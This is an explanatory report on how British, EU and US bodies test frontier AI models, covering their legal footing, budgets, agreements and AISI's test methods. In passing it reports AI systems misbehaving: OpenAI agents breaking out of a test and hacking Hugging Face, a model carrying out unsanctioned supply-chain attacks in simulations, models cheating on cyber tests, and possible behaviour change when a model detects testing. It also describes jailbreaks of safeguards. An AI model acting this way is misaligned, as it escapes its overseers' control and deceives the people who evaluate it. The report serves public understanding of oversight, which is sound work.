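# Government Safety Testing of AI Models in the UK, the EU and the United States: Voluntary Agreements and Legal Duties

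## Who tests AI models for governments, and what does a test consist of?

In government safety testing of AI models, public bodies test advanced models, or supervise the developers' own tests, to find out what harm the models could do. The testing covers frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) run their own tests on models that companies choose to hand over. The European Commission's AI Office supervises companies that EU law requires to test their own models.

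### Three bodies and their changes of name

Britain acted first. In 2023 Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, met the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in Downing Street. By his account, which The New York Times reported in May 2026, the pace of AI development surprised even them. His government formed a Frontier AI Taskforce that year and made it a permanent AI Safety Institute on 2 November, the closing day of an international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. According to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, the institute would test models before and after release for risks ranging from bias and misinformation to the extreme case of humanity losing control of AI.

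In February 2025 the UK government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The technology secretary, Peter Kyle (2025), told the chair of a House of Commons committee that the new name better fitted a focus on risks with security implications, and he listed chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute has also kept parts of its old remit that are not on Kyle's list. Its research areas still include whether AI systems reliably behave as intended, how people can control systems that do not, and how AI might influence people's views. The examples it gives no longer include bias.

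In July 2026 Andy Burnham's new government disbanded the institute's parent, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and moved the institute to the Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet, as it announced in *AI to power change at the heart of government*. Computer Weekly's *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham’s AI plans* reports that Lionel Tarassenko, a crossbench peer, warned the Lords that a new department takes twelve months to settle, which he equated with three generations of frontier models.

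The American centre has had three names in three years. The Biden administration founded it in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it CAISI. The department's announcement, quoted in ASME's *Commerce Department Launches New Center to Guide AI Standards and Security*, included the complaint that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". The work changed less than the rhetoric, and in May 2026 Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reported that the centre's core function was still to evaluate frontier models for cybersecurity, biological and chemical weapons risks.

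The centre took its third name, Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), in autumn 2026. The change probably follows from an executive order of late September in which President Trump instructed federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’* describes the order. The centre was called CAISI when companies signed their agreements in May 2026, so readers will see that name most often. The task list in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* also gives the centre a commercial and diplomatic role. It must look for hidden backdoors in the AI systems of America's adversaries and defend American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments.

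In April 2026 the centre's new director, Collin Burns, left after four days; White House officials had reportedly worried about his ties to Anthropic, his former employer. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned within months, and the head of NIST has also served as acting director since then. In November, the Associated Press article *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) cited two former officials who said that the centre's staff now reported informally to a White House office. Critics fear that politicians could alter or suppress the centre's findings, while others think that being closer to the President could give it more influence and perhaps more money.

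Unlike AISI and CAISI, which are closer to laboratories, the EU's AI Office is a supervisor that enforces a law. The Commission set it up in 2024 to apply the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, and to supervise companies that provide general-purpose models. The heaviest duties apply to "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", a class that legislators presumed to start at 10^25 floating-point operations (elementary calculations) of training.

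### Staff and money

AISI says it receives £66 million per financial year. CAISI gets about $10 million, which the Associated Press puts at roughly one-eighth of the British budget.

Two larger British totals also circulate, £240 million and £360 million, but neither is annual. The £240 million comes from the government's Spending Review of June 2025. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reported it as AISI's share of £2 billion for AI, and Highways Magazine reported that the £2 billion covers 2026-27 to 2029-30. Spread evenly over those four years, £240 million is £60 million a year, close to the institute's own figure. At about $1.33 to the pound, it also matches the one-eighth ratio almost exactly.

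The New York Times gave £360 million as the government money behind the institute in May 2026, without a period or a breakdown. The figure is most likely a running total of the £240 million and some £120 million for the years between the institute's founding in 2023 and the start of the new settlement. In October 2026 the government promised the institute an additional £120 million, as AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reported. Adding that to the £240 million also gives £360 million, but the promise came five months after the Times article, so it cannot explain the newspaper's figure. AFP gave no period for the new money either, so its effect on the annual budget is unclear.

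Headcounts are only approximate. The New York Times put AISI's staff at roughly 100, while the institute says it has more than 100 technical staff, plus policy and operations staff. Outside the senior leadership, AISI salaries go no higher than £145,000, and many of the staff turned down multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies to work there. The Associated Press gave no number for CAISI but called it "tiny". By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 model assessments, according to the Commerce Department.

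The press comparisons of safety staff leave out the EU's AI Office. Its figure would not be comparable anyway, because EU law makes companies responsible for routine testing. The Office needs enough people who can read a company's risk assessment, see what is missing and, if necessary, examine the model.

### What a test can measure

Safety testers measure three different things about a model: what it can do, how well its safeguards hold, and how it behaves when left to act on its own.

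A capability test measures the upper limit of what a model can do. AISI, for example, uses a 32-step simulated attack on a company's computer network that would usually take a skilled human hacker 20 hours. In spring 2026 it found that models from Anthropic and OpenAI could complete the attack much faster. To get near a model's limit, testers give it tools, a computing budget, careful instructions and sometimes extra training, which is known as elicitation. The results are therefore weak evidence of whether an ordinary user could get the same help with an attack. A poor score is also hard to interpret, because the model may lack the ability or the testers may have failed to draw it out.

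Safeguards are the measures that limit what users can get a model to do. They include training it to refuse, filters that screen its answers, monitoring, and controls on accounts. Testers try to get past them as an attacker would. The New York Times watched four AISI experts ask a chatbot for the ingredients of an anthrax weapon. The chatbot refused. The experts then used an algorithm to send it thousands of automated prompts, and it eventually produced a list of materials and a step-by-step recipe. On another occasion, the same team took about six hours to get hacking advice out of OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model. AISI has found major gaps in every leading model it has tested, so models are better compared by how much effort it takes to break their safeguards, such as whether it takes a specialist team weeks or anybody can talk their way past them in an afternoon.

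Testing how models behave became pressing once companies began to release them as agents, programs that plan and carry out many steps without a person prompting each one. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies how to evaluate agents, gave the Associated Press the example of an agent asked to book a flight. Older tests checked only whether the right booking existed at the end, so an agent could pass despite making a huge mistake along the way. A tester has to review the whole sequence of steps to notice such a mistake. Kapoor said there is still no standard process for this, even for a task as simple as booking a flight.

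Tests of behaviour are also the most vulnerable to evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. A model that completes a 32-step attack has shown that it can do so, whether or not it recognised the test. Good conduct in a test is weaker evidence, because the same model might act differently when it sees no signs of a test. AISI researches whether models do this.

Capability, safeguards and an agent's behaviour have to be measured separately. A model that could help an expert attacker may have safeguards that few people can break, and a weaker model may have no effective safeguards. Neither fact shows whether an agent will follow its instructions when left running overnight with access to a company's servers. CAISI's stated focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons leans towards capability, while AISI's programme covers all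 three.

### Legal instruments, from weakest to strongest

How much a government can learn from these tests depends on what it can require a company to do, and that power varies considerably across the voluntary agreements and legal duties.

A memorandum of understanding states in writing what each side intends. It usually creates no legal obligation, so a company can stop cooperating without breaking the law. The agreements that give AISI and CAISI access to models are voluntary in this sense, as is the September 2026 safety pact in which Trump asked leading AI companies for "tremendous self-policing".

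A code of practice is voluntary too, but it can be linked to a law. A company can show that it complies with the EU's AI Act by following the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. If it declines to sign the code, it must still comply with the Act and show this by other means.

An executive order is a US President's instruction to federal agencies. It binds the agencies but does not by itself bind private companies, and a later President can revoke it. For example, the September order on terminology required agencies to use "Super Intelligence" in their official communications, while Elon Musk's decision to rename his company SpaceXAI to SpaceXSI, which he announced, was voluntary.

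A licence requirement applies directly to the companies. The government bans anyone from doing something, such as exporting a certain technology, without its permission, and it can attach conditions to that permission. Officials need a statute that authorises this, but it doesn't have to be one written with AI in mind. The US government might therefore be able to use export controls to require testing, even though Congress has passed no law on model testing.

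A statute is the strongest of these instruments. It can require companies to test their models, report the results or admit inspectors, and can set penalties for those that refuse. The EU has such a law for frontier models, and some American states have passed their own. CAISI had no permanent legal basis in May 2026, though members of Congress had drafted bills to give it one. Whether Britain should legislate is still an open question. After OpenAI's agents broke out of a test in July 2026 and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, Chi Onwurah, chair of the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, wrote to the minister for AI. Her letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), raised the choice between relying on voluntary commitments and adding "statutory requirements".

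The arrangements differ in their legal basis, the access that testers get, what the public sees of the results, and what happens to a company that will not cooperate.

| | Legal footing | Access | Publication | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Voluntary agreements | AISI tests what companies hand over, often before release | AISI publishes some findings and keeps many private | None; AISI has no regulatory power |
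| European Union | Statute, with a voluntary Code of Practice | Companies test their own models; the Commission can inspect | Companies send their model reports to the AI Office | The Commission can fine companies |
| United States (federal) | Voluntary agreements | CAISI tests what companies hand over, often before release | CAISI published some assessments, then stopped during 2026 | None through CAISI; export controls are a separate power |

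### A test is not a permit

AISI and CAISI can give a company their findings, and the company decides what to do about them. Xander Davies, who leads AISI's team of simulated attackers, told The New York Times that his team usually reports a weakness, and the company then tries to fix it and reports back. This can make a model safer, but it gives AISI no veto over the model's release. In medicine, by contrast, one agency both weighs the evidence on a drug and decides whether the manufacturer may sell it. Britain and the EU have no such arrangement for frontier AI, and CAISI's agreements do not create one in the United States.

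In April 2026 Anthropic announced its Mythos model but withheld it from the public because it feared the model could find and exploit security flaws in networks around the world. AISI had access for testing and published its findings six days after the announcement. Security experts cited the findings widely, but Anthropic had already decided to withhold the model, and no British or American law on testing had required it to do so.

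EU law goes further by requiring a company to be able to show that it has assessed the risks of a general-purpose model and dealt with them. The company can be fined if it has not, but it does not need the AI Office's approval before it releases the model.

In the Associated Press article, Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology nonprofit, asked what role government testing plays if the largest companies are also setting up internal evaluation systems and hiring outside evaluators. One reason for governments to test models is that they need the knowledge for their own decisions. On 30 November 2026, Burnham told a parliamentary committee that AISI believed, but was not certain, that AI capabilities could grow faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* reported that he planned to make control of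 AI the main goal of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027.

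## What do voluntary agreements give Britain's AI Security Institute?

AISI is a research body inside the British government with no statutory powers, so it cannot demand a model from a company or stop a release. No British regulator has either power, according to *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*, a September 2026 statement by the Joint Committee on Human Rights, a cross-party group of MPs and peers. The British laws that could cover AI mostly apply once somebody uses a system, and they make the user responsible, not the company that designed it.

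In practice, though, companies have shown AISI far more than they have promised in public.

### What the companies promised

The government has published memoranda of understanding with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. All date from 2025, when AISI was still part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), and much of their text is about economic opportunities.

Peter Kyle and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed the first in February. DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025) deals mainly with AI in public services, support for start-ups and Anthropic's data on how people use its models. Under the only bullet point on AISI, the two sides "will continue their research collaboration" on the capabilities and security risks of AI systems. Anthropic doesn't promise AISI access to any model.

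The wording in DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (July 2025) is weaker still. OpenAI and the government agree to work together on understanding and reducing risks. This work "may include" expanding OpenAI's existing partnership with AISI and setting up a new programme for sharing technical information, but the wording requires neither.

Only Google DeepMind made a promise about models. In DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (December 2025), the company promises to give AISI "priority technical access to its frontier models" and to exchange information on signs that AI progress is speeding up. The memorandum runs for 36 months. The company's announcement, *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute* (Isaac and Larter, 2025), describes the partnership as one for foundational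 research on security and safety, so the access may serve joint research as much as pre-release checks.

All three memoranda say they are voluntary and not legally binding. None sets a deadline for handing over a model before release, specifies how many versions AISI may examine, or gives AISI a right to test again after the company makes changes. "Priority" is also undefined. Google DeepMind could therefore give AISI one version of a model the day before launch and still claim to have honoured its agreement.

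Besides the memoranda, Anthropic and OpenAI both refer to agreements with AISI that cover testing. AISI's access also predates the memoranda. According to *Updates on AISI's work*, the institute's dated list of its posts, by February 2024 it had begun testing models before their release, a year before its memorandum with Anthropic.

That April the British and American institutes agreed to develop tests together, as the US Department of Commerce's *U.S. and UK Announce Partnership on Science of AI Safety* records. They ran joint pre-deployment tests of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November and of OpenAI's o1 in December. Microsoft joined in May 2026 with a partnership that covers tests of high-risk capabilities and of safeguards.

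AISI can test open-weight models without their developers' agreement, because the files that make up these models are public and anyone with enough computing power can run them. In July 2026 AISI reported that two such models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. AISI relies most on developers' goodwill to test the most advanced closed models, especially in the weeks before their release.

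### Inside one round of testing

*Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (OpenAI, 2025) gives the fullest public account of how AISI works. It describes how AISI examined OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse between May and August 2025.

A round of testing begins when a company tells AISI about an upcoming model or product. The memoranda set no notice period, so the company decides how much time the testers get. OpenAI brought AISI in about two months before releasing ChatGPT Agent and three months before releasing GPT-5.

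The company then gives AISI access to a checkpoint, which is one saved version of a model. Development usually continues during testing, so the public may get a different version. For instance, AISI used a pre-release snapshot to test whether Claude Opus 4.5 behaved as intended.

AISI also gets versions of models that the public never sees. OpenAI supplied "helpful-only" variants, which lack some of the usual guardrails and so show what a model can do when it doesn't refuse. It switched off selected protections so that AISI could examine the others one at a time, and it disabled the system that bans suspicious accounts. It also let AISI read the written reasoning of the models that OpenAI uses to monitor conversations. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), Anthropic provided versions ranging from completely unprotected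 to fully safeguarded, along with documents on the design of its defences and their known weaknesses.

AISI then runs the tests. In a capability test, it gives a model the same task several times with a fixed computing budget. To test OpenAI's safeguards, it put together a team of biosecurity experts and people who attack AI systems.

AISI reports its findings to companies during testing. It sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports, and the two teams met roughly once a week. Anthropic was in daily contact with AISI during critical phases. OpenAI responded to some reports by changing its product, and to others by changing how it enforced its policies or retraining its classifiers (programs that detect forbidden content). AISI then attacked the improved version, and the process repeated.

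OpenAI is describing its own good conduct here, and it doesn't say how many weaknesses remained at the end. AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* supports the account in outline. It calls the work voluntary and says that AISI benefited from in-depth access, including tools and details of safeguards that the companies keep private. But the repeat testing, which produced much of the benefit, happened because OpenAI wanted it.

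### The simulated network attacks of 2026

AISI's most widely cited results come from The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack that starts with reconnaissance and ends with control of a whole company network. The testers explicitly told the model to attack, gave it access to the network, and let it use up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes.

In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the exercise, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. According to the AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, it completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview also succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level "capture the flag" tasks, in which a model must break into a target system and retrieve hidden data. Before April 2025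 no model could complete any task at that level.

The model failed a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which involves operational technology, the systems that run industrial machinery. It got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part of the network, so the failure is only weak evidence of how it would do against the machinery itself.

A month later, AISI had results for a newer checkpoint of the same model, which Anthropic had given it. The checkpoint finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10. The AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports these results.

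Ten attempts is a small sample, so even if the two checkpoints of Mythos Preview were equally good at The Last Ones, a gap this wide in the newer one's favour would turn up by chance nearly one time in five. Cooling Tower makes chance a less convincing explanation, because the April version had never finished it. AISI concluded that later versions of the same model can bring a notable jump in capability, without a new model release. That makes AISI's lack of any right to re-test more serious. The institute saw the stronger version because Anthropic supplied it. Otherwise, the public record would have stayed at 3 out of 10.

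The simulations are easier than real targets in several ways. Nobody defends the network, it lacks common security tools, and the model isn't penalised for setting off alarms. AISI therefore claimed only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company systems once it had access to the network. It said it could not tell whether the model could attack well-defended ones. But the models were still improving when they reached the limit on their computing budget, so an attacker with a larger budget could presumably get more out of them. AISI also reported in July 2026 that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber capability tests, so interpreting a score requires checking what the model did.

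Sceptics cited in Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* point out that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks and launched without leading to a catastrophe. This is a good reason not to treat a simulation as a forecast. But the lack of a catastrophe doesn't show that the capability is harmless, because models are launched with safeguards.

AISI also uses its access to track how quickly models are improving across companies. It measures the length of cyber tasks by the time a human expert would need, and estimates the longest task a model can complete with 80% reliability. In November 2025, AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends.

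By May, AISI was running out of tasks hard enough to measure new models. Only six tasks in the set would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even when limited to 2.5 million tokens instead of 100 million. AISI could not say whether the two models marked a new, faster trend. Even so, the series compares rival companies' models under the same conditions, sometimes before release, which no single developer could easily do.

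### How long the safeguards hold

When AISI tests safeguards, it mainly looks for a "universal jailbreak", a method that works across a range of forbidden requests. Its first *Frontier AI Trends Report*, launched in December 2025, reports that the time AISI's specialists needed to find one rose from minutes to hours between model generations.

That is real progress, though hours of work is not much of an obstacle for a determined group. Criminals might need longer than AISI's specialists, who may have advantages that criminals lack. In the OpenAI tests, the specialists had inside information and no fear of losing their accounts, and OpenAI said that some of the failures they found would be much harder for an outsider to find.

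It also matters how easily the company can detect an attack. According to OpenAI, by the end of the 2025 tests AISI needed sophisticated techniques to get past the full set of protections, and it triggered many warnings while developing them. A real attacker would probably have lost the account before finishing. This protection depends on the company monitoring its users, so it doesn't work for a model that people run on their own computers.

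Expert hours may also not remain a good measure of a defence's strength. In February 2026 AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. If attackers can automate the search too, they may need only computing time to break a defence that would take a specialist a day.

### Would legal powers give AISI more?

Supporters of the voluntary model can argue that it lets AISI change its tests quickly. Since 2023 AISI has moved from questioning chatbots to capture-the-flag tasks and then to whole simulated networks, and it is now building networks with active defences because the undefended ones are becoming too easy. A law that prescribed particular tests in 2023 would have required the wrong ones by 2026. A well-drafted law could avoid this by leaving the choice of tests to a regulator, so the argument applies mainly to laws that specify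 the tests themselves.

Candour is hard to require by law. Anthropic gave government testers a list of known weaknesses in its defences. A company would probably hesitate to give such a list to a body that could use it as evidence for a fine. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said in a statement quoted by Computer Weekly that the work aimed to find vulnerabilities with developers and fix them "before they are widely used". To do that, AISI needs the developers' engineers to answer its questions in full.

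Voluntary agreements also give AISI access to models that a law might miss. Britain could fairly easily set conditions for companies that sell AI systems there, but a duty that applied only to products on the British market might not have covered Mythos Preview, which AISI tested even though Anthropic withheld it from the public. Taylor (2026) writes in *The UK's AI Security Institute* that the institute "keeps the UK in touch with the US and China", though its position is delicate as calls for regulation grow.

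The objection to voluntary agreements is that AISI keeps these benefits only as long as the companies want it to. The companies choose which model and version AISI tests and when, and the US government has asked them to let it test first. A company that gave AISI less time or a weaker checkpoint would break no law, and since AISI keeps many findings private, the public might never hear of it. Ministers may also be slow to complain, because a government that hopes for investment from a company has a reason to stay on good terms with it. In the same memoranda, the government discusses AI Growth Zones with OpenAI and a "Gemini for Government" service with Google, though the documents state that they don't affect procurement decisions.

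A second weakness is that AISI cannot make a company delay a model's release when it finds a problem. On 28 September 2026 it reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. Such attacks reach their victims through software that the victims trust. OpenAI had begun releasing the model on 3 September, and no British body could have made it wait.

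The disagreement is over whether AISI could have legal backing without losing the companies' trust. Parliament could create a regulator with the power to block a release and leave AISI as a research body. Companies would then want to know what AISI passes on to the regulator, and some might share less, but they could no longer withhold everything. Neither side has much direct evidence, because Britain has only tried voluntary agreements.

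### Proposals for a British law

The Joint Committee on Human Rights made the most detailed recent proposal on 14 September 2026. It called for an AI bill with heavier duties for riskier systems, and for a single independent oversight body. ITPro's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* reports that this body would set codes of practice and transparency requirements and could impose sanctions. Unlike AISI, which has no power over releases, the body would also have the authority to test systems before they reach the market and to withdraw risky ones, according to Ludlam, Beard and O'Connor (2026) in *AI & Human Rights*, an analysis for the law firm Brabners.

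The committee's proposals go beyond testing to prohibitions, including on developing very powerful systems such as artificial general intelligence and superintelligence, according to Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI*. The committee's chair, Alex Sobel, accused the government of lacking urgency. TRT Haber's *İngiliz Parlamentosu’ndan yapay zeka yasası çağrısı* reports his argument that a wait-and-see approach in such a fast-moving sector means noticing the growing risks too late.

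The Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, saw a smaller gap in the law. It told the committee that AI's challenges to privacy were complex but not "insurmountable under the current legislation". Its evidence concerned personal data and doesn't address the committee's complaint that nobody can test a frontier model before release.

Ludlam and colleagues doubt that one regulator could know enough about every sector, and they point out that developers keep updating AI systems after release. The Mythos Preview results support the second point. A regulator that approved the April checkpoint would have approved a model noticeably weaker at attacks than the one AISI tested by May, so a regulator with the power to test models before release would also need the power to retest them.

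A separate Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill has reached Parliament. Mondaq's *What Should AI Regulation Look Like* describes it as the latest in a series of private members' bills to curb or control AI development. Members who are not ministers introduce such bills, and few become law without the government's support. Members often use them mainly to make ministers state a position.

The government has so far avoided committing itself to the committee's bill. On 12 October it announced measures in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). Muncaster (2026) reported in *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* that they included some changes to legislation and new arrangements for responding to incidents. On the same day, AISI published its view of which technical practices frontier developers most urgently need and how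 it would work with industry on them. The government's reply to the committee was due by 14 November, but according to Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights*, the deadline passed "with no commitments".

Burnham set out the latest position on 30 November, two days after speaking to Amodei and to Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. He had asked AISI to publish de Zoete and Burnikell's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), the briefing it had sent him. According to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, he wants international agreement on four "guardrails". One is that independent experts can check whether developers are managing the risks. He will chair a new cabinet committee on AI, and AISI is to publish details of proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami.

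Burnham said that "elected governments serving the public" must shape AI's future. He asked the companies to be transparent and responsible, and offered AISI's help with independent evaluation of their models.

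## What have AI companies agreed to let the US government test?

As in Britain, the US government gets access to unreleased AI models only when companies agree to it. Five developers have agreements with CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre. Since June 2026, an executive order has also invited developers to show the security agencies the models most capable of hacking. In September, six companies signed a safety accord at the White House, in which they promised access for private auditors but not for the government.

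### The agreements with CAISI

Anthropic and OpenAI made the first agreements with CAISI in 2024, when it was still called the US AI Safety Institute. The agreements set up a framework for access to each company's "major new models" before and after public release, according to *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing for Congress. Those terms are more specific than anything in the two companies' British memoranda. But the agreements did not provide for any public account of the tests, and they covered no other frontier developer.

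The testing agreements also continued under Trump, although he revoked Biden's 2023 executive order on AI safety on the day he took office. CAISI renegotiated them to fit Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's instructions and the administration's AI Action Plan. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced this on 5 May 2026, along with new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It does not list what changed in the older agreements.

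CAISI can test the companies' models before release and again afterwards. The companies' cooperation still matters after release because, although anyone can pay to use a released model, only the developer can supply a version without its safeguards. NIST says developers "frequently" give CAISI models with reduced or removed safeguards, so some tests may use models that still have them. A low score on such a test may only show that the model refused.

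The agreements also support testing in classified environments, where testers can use secret questions, for example about weapons or unpatched flaws in government networks. CAISI is small and would struggle to employ its own specialists in every field, but evaluators from other agencies may take part. They give CAISI regular feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of government experts on AI and national security that CAISI convenes.

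CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, including some of advanced models that the developers had not released. The total includes tests done before and after release, but NIST did not say how many of each. It also did not mention a minimum notice period, a right to see later checkpoints or any consequence for a company that stops cooperating. The announcement describes the resulting changes to products as voluntary.

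In March 2026, CAISI also partnered with OpenMined, a nonprofit, to develop ways of evaluating AI systems while keeping data confidential (Edwards, 2026, *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*). This work could make companies more willing to share.

### The bill to put CAISI into law

Because CAISI has no founding statute, the Commerce Department could reorganise or close it. A bill from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, would give the centre a permanent legal basis. The House Science Committee approved the bill unanimously on 25 June 2026. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that it would authorise $20 million a year from fiscal 2027 to 2032 and rename the centre again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation.

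Obernolte himself called the $20 million "insufficient". He proposed an amendment for $100 million but withdrew it because nobody yet knew how much the centre needed. He also withdrew a proposal to lift the bill's cap on how many "critical technical experts" the centre could hire. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, supported more money but wanted to settle the figure later. Even $100 million would only have given the centre roughly the same funding as its British counterpart.

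A legal basis would protect the centre from a commerce secretary who wanted to close it, but would not necessarily give it power over companies. Nothing in Roll Call's account of the bill suggests that a developer would have to hand over a model.

After committee approval, a bill must still pass the full House and the Senate before the President can sign it. In June, Obernolte was still talking about getting his bill ready for the House floor. In November, the centre's allocation was still $10 million a year. Any bill that has not become law when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in a Congress where Democrats control both chambers.

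Codification might then come as part of a larger bill. In June, Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, were drafting a wider AI framework that included it. By November, Trahan was reworking their FRONTIER Act and might go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to her changes, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026).

### Executive Order 14409, clause by clause

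Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, two months after Anthropic announced Mythos. He had called off the signing of an earlier version because he did not want the government to slow innovation, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Most of the order, published in full in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), concerns the defence of computer networks. Section 3, on frontier models, gave the Treasury, the Department of War and the Department of Homeland Security 60 days to set up a testing scheme.

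Clause (a) requires the agencies to create a classified benchmark, a set of tests that measure how well a model can carry out cyber operations. They must also set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The order gives no number or public definition, so a developer may not know in advance whether its model will qualify.

The same clause gives the "determination" to the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the signals intelligence agency, after consultation with other officials. The wording is loose, but read strictly, it seems to let the director set the threshold. Ropes & Gray, a law firm, reads it as letting the director decide whether a particular model is covered. The director probably has both powers, since the order gives no other official the job of applying the threshold.

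The director must consult officials including the National Cyber Director, the President's science adviser and the head of CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency. The Commerce Department isn't on that list, though it has a consulting role in the overall scheme. Only four weeks earlier, NIST had described CAISI as industry's main point of contact in government for testing commercial AI.

Clause (b) tells the agencies to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under it, a developer can ask whether a model still in development is covered. It can also give the government access to a covered model "for a period of up to 30 days" before the planned release to "other trusted partners", and work with the government to choose those partners. The government's access is subject to confidentiality and intellectual property protections, but the order leaves their details to negotiation. The clause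 imposes duties only on the agencies, which must offer the framework to developers but cannot require them to accept it under this clause.

Clause (c) bars reading section 3 as authority for mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models. This limit applies only to section 3. Section 5 of the order preserves the agencies' existing legal powers, and by July the government had used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to a model. Congress can also still pass a licensing law.

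The Congressional Research Service pointed out that the order relies on existing budgets and leaves unclear what resources the agencies will have to build a benchmark.

### When the 30 days begin and end

Under the order, the 30 days end when the company releases the model to trusted partners, though news reports often describe them as a period before a model's release. The release to partners may come long before the public release, or there may be no public release at all. If a company planned to give a new model to banks and utilities on 1 March 2027 and to the public on 1 May, the 30 days would end on 1 March.

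| Date | What happens | What section 3 provides |
|---|---|---|
| 4 January | The company asks whether its model is covered | A right to ask, but no deadline for the answer |
| 18 January | The NSA director designates the model | A classified threshold |
| 30 January | The government gets access | The earliest start under the 30-day limit |
| 1 March | Banks and utilities get the model | The end of the 30 days |
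| 1 May | The public gets the model | Nothing |

In this example, the government gets access 91 days before the public does. If the 30 days were counted back from the public release, the government would get access on 1 April, a month after the banks did.

The order's choice of date makes sense if its aim is to protect networks. Section 2 seeks to give covered models to defenders such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities, so they can find and fix weaknesses before attackers have equally good tools. Anthropic had already taken this approach with Mythos. It gave the model to a small group of partners, including banks and large technology companies, and added another 150 organisations on the day Trump signed the order, Fortune (2026) reported. A period that ended with public release would have been useless for Mythos, which Anthropic was withholding from the public.

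But the 30 days are a maximum. A company that gave the government access on 26 February, three days before the banks got it, would still comply with the order. The agencies might have asked for more time in the framework they negotiated, but the order doesn't require it.

The order also does not cover changes to the model after 1 March. The company could train it further in the two months before the public release, and the improved version would reach the public without being tested again under section 3. CAISI's agreements allow tests after release, so they could fill part of this gap if the company cooperated.

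A company may also release a model directly to the public, without giving it to partners first. Section 3 then has no date from which to count back. The company and the agencies could treat the public release as the deadline, but they would have to agree on that themselves.

### Who has joined the framework?

On 3 August the White House said that the framework was final. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that a White House official said the agencies had met their deadline and talks on the next steps were under way. The White House did not publish the document or say when companies would start using it.

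Semafor's *View* reported that the White House had discussed the framework with OpenAI and Anthropic. It also cited a Politico report that the vetting would cover only the top models from American developers and exempt cheaper ones. If so, the framework would leave out the Chinese open-weight models that AISI found to be only months behind closed models at hacking.

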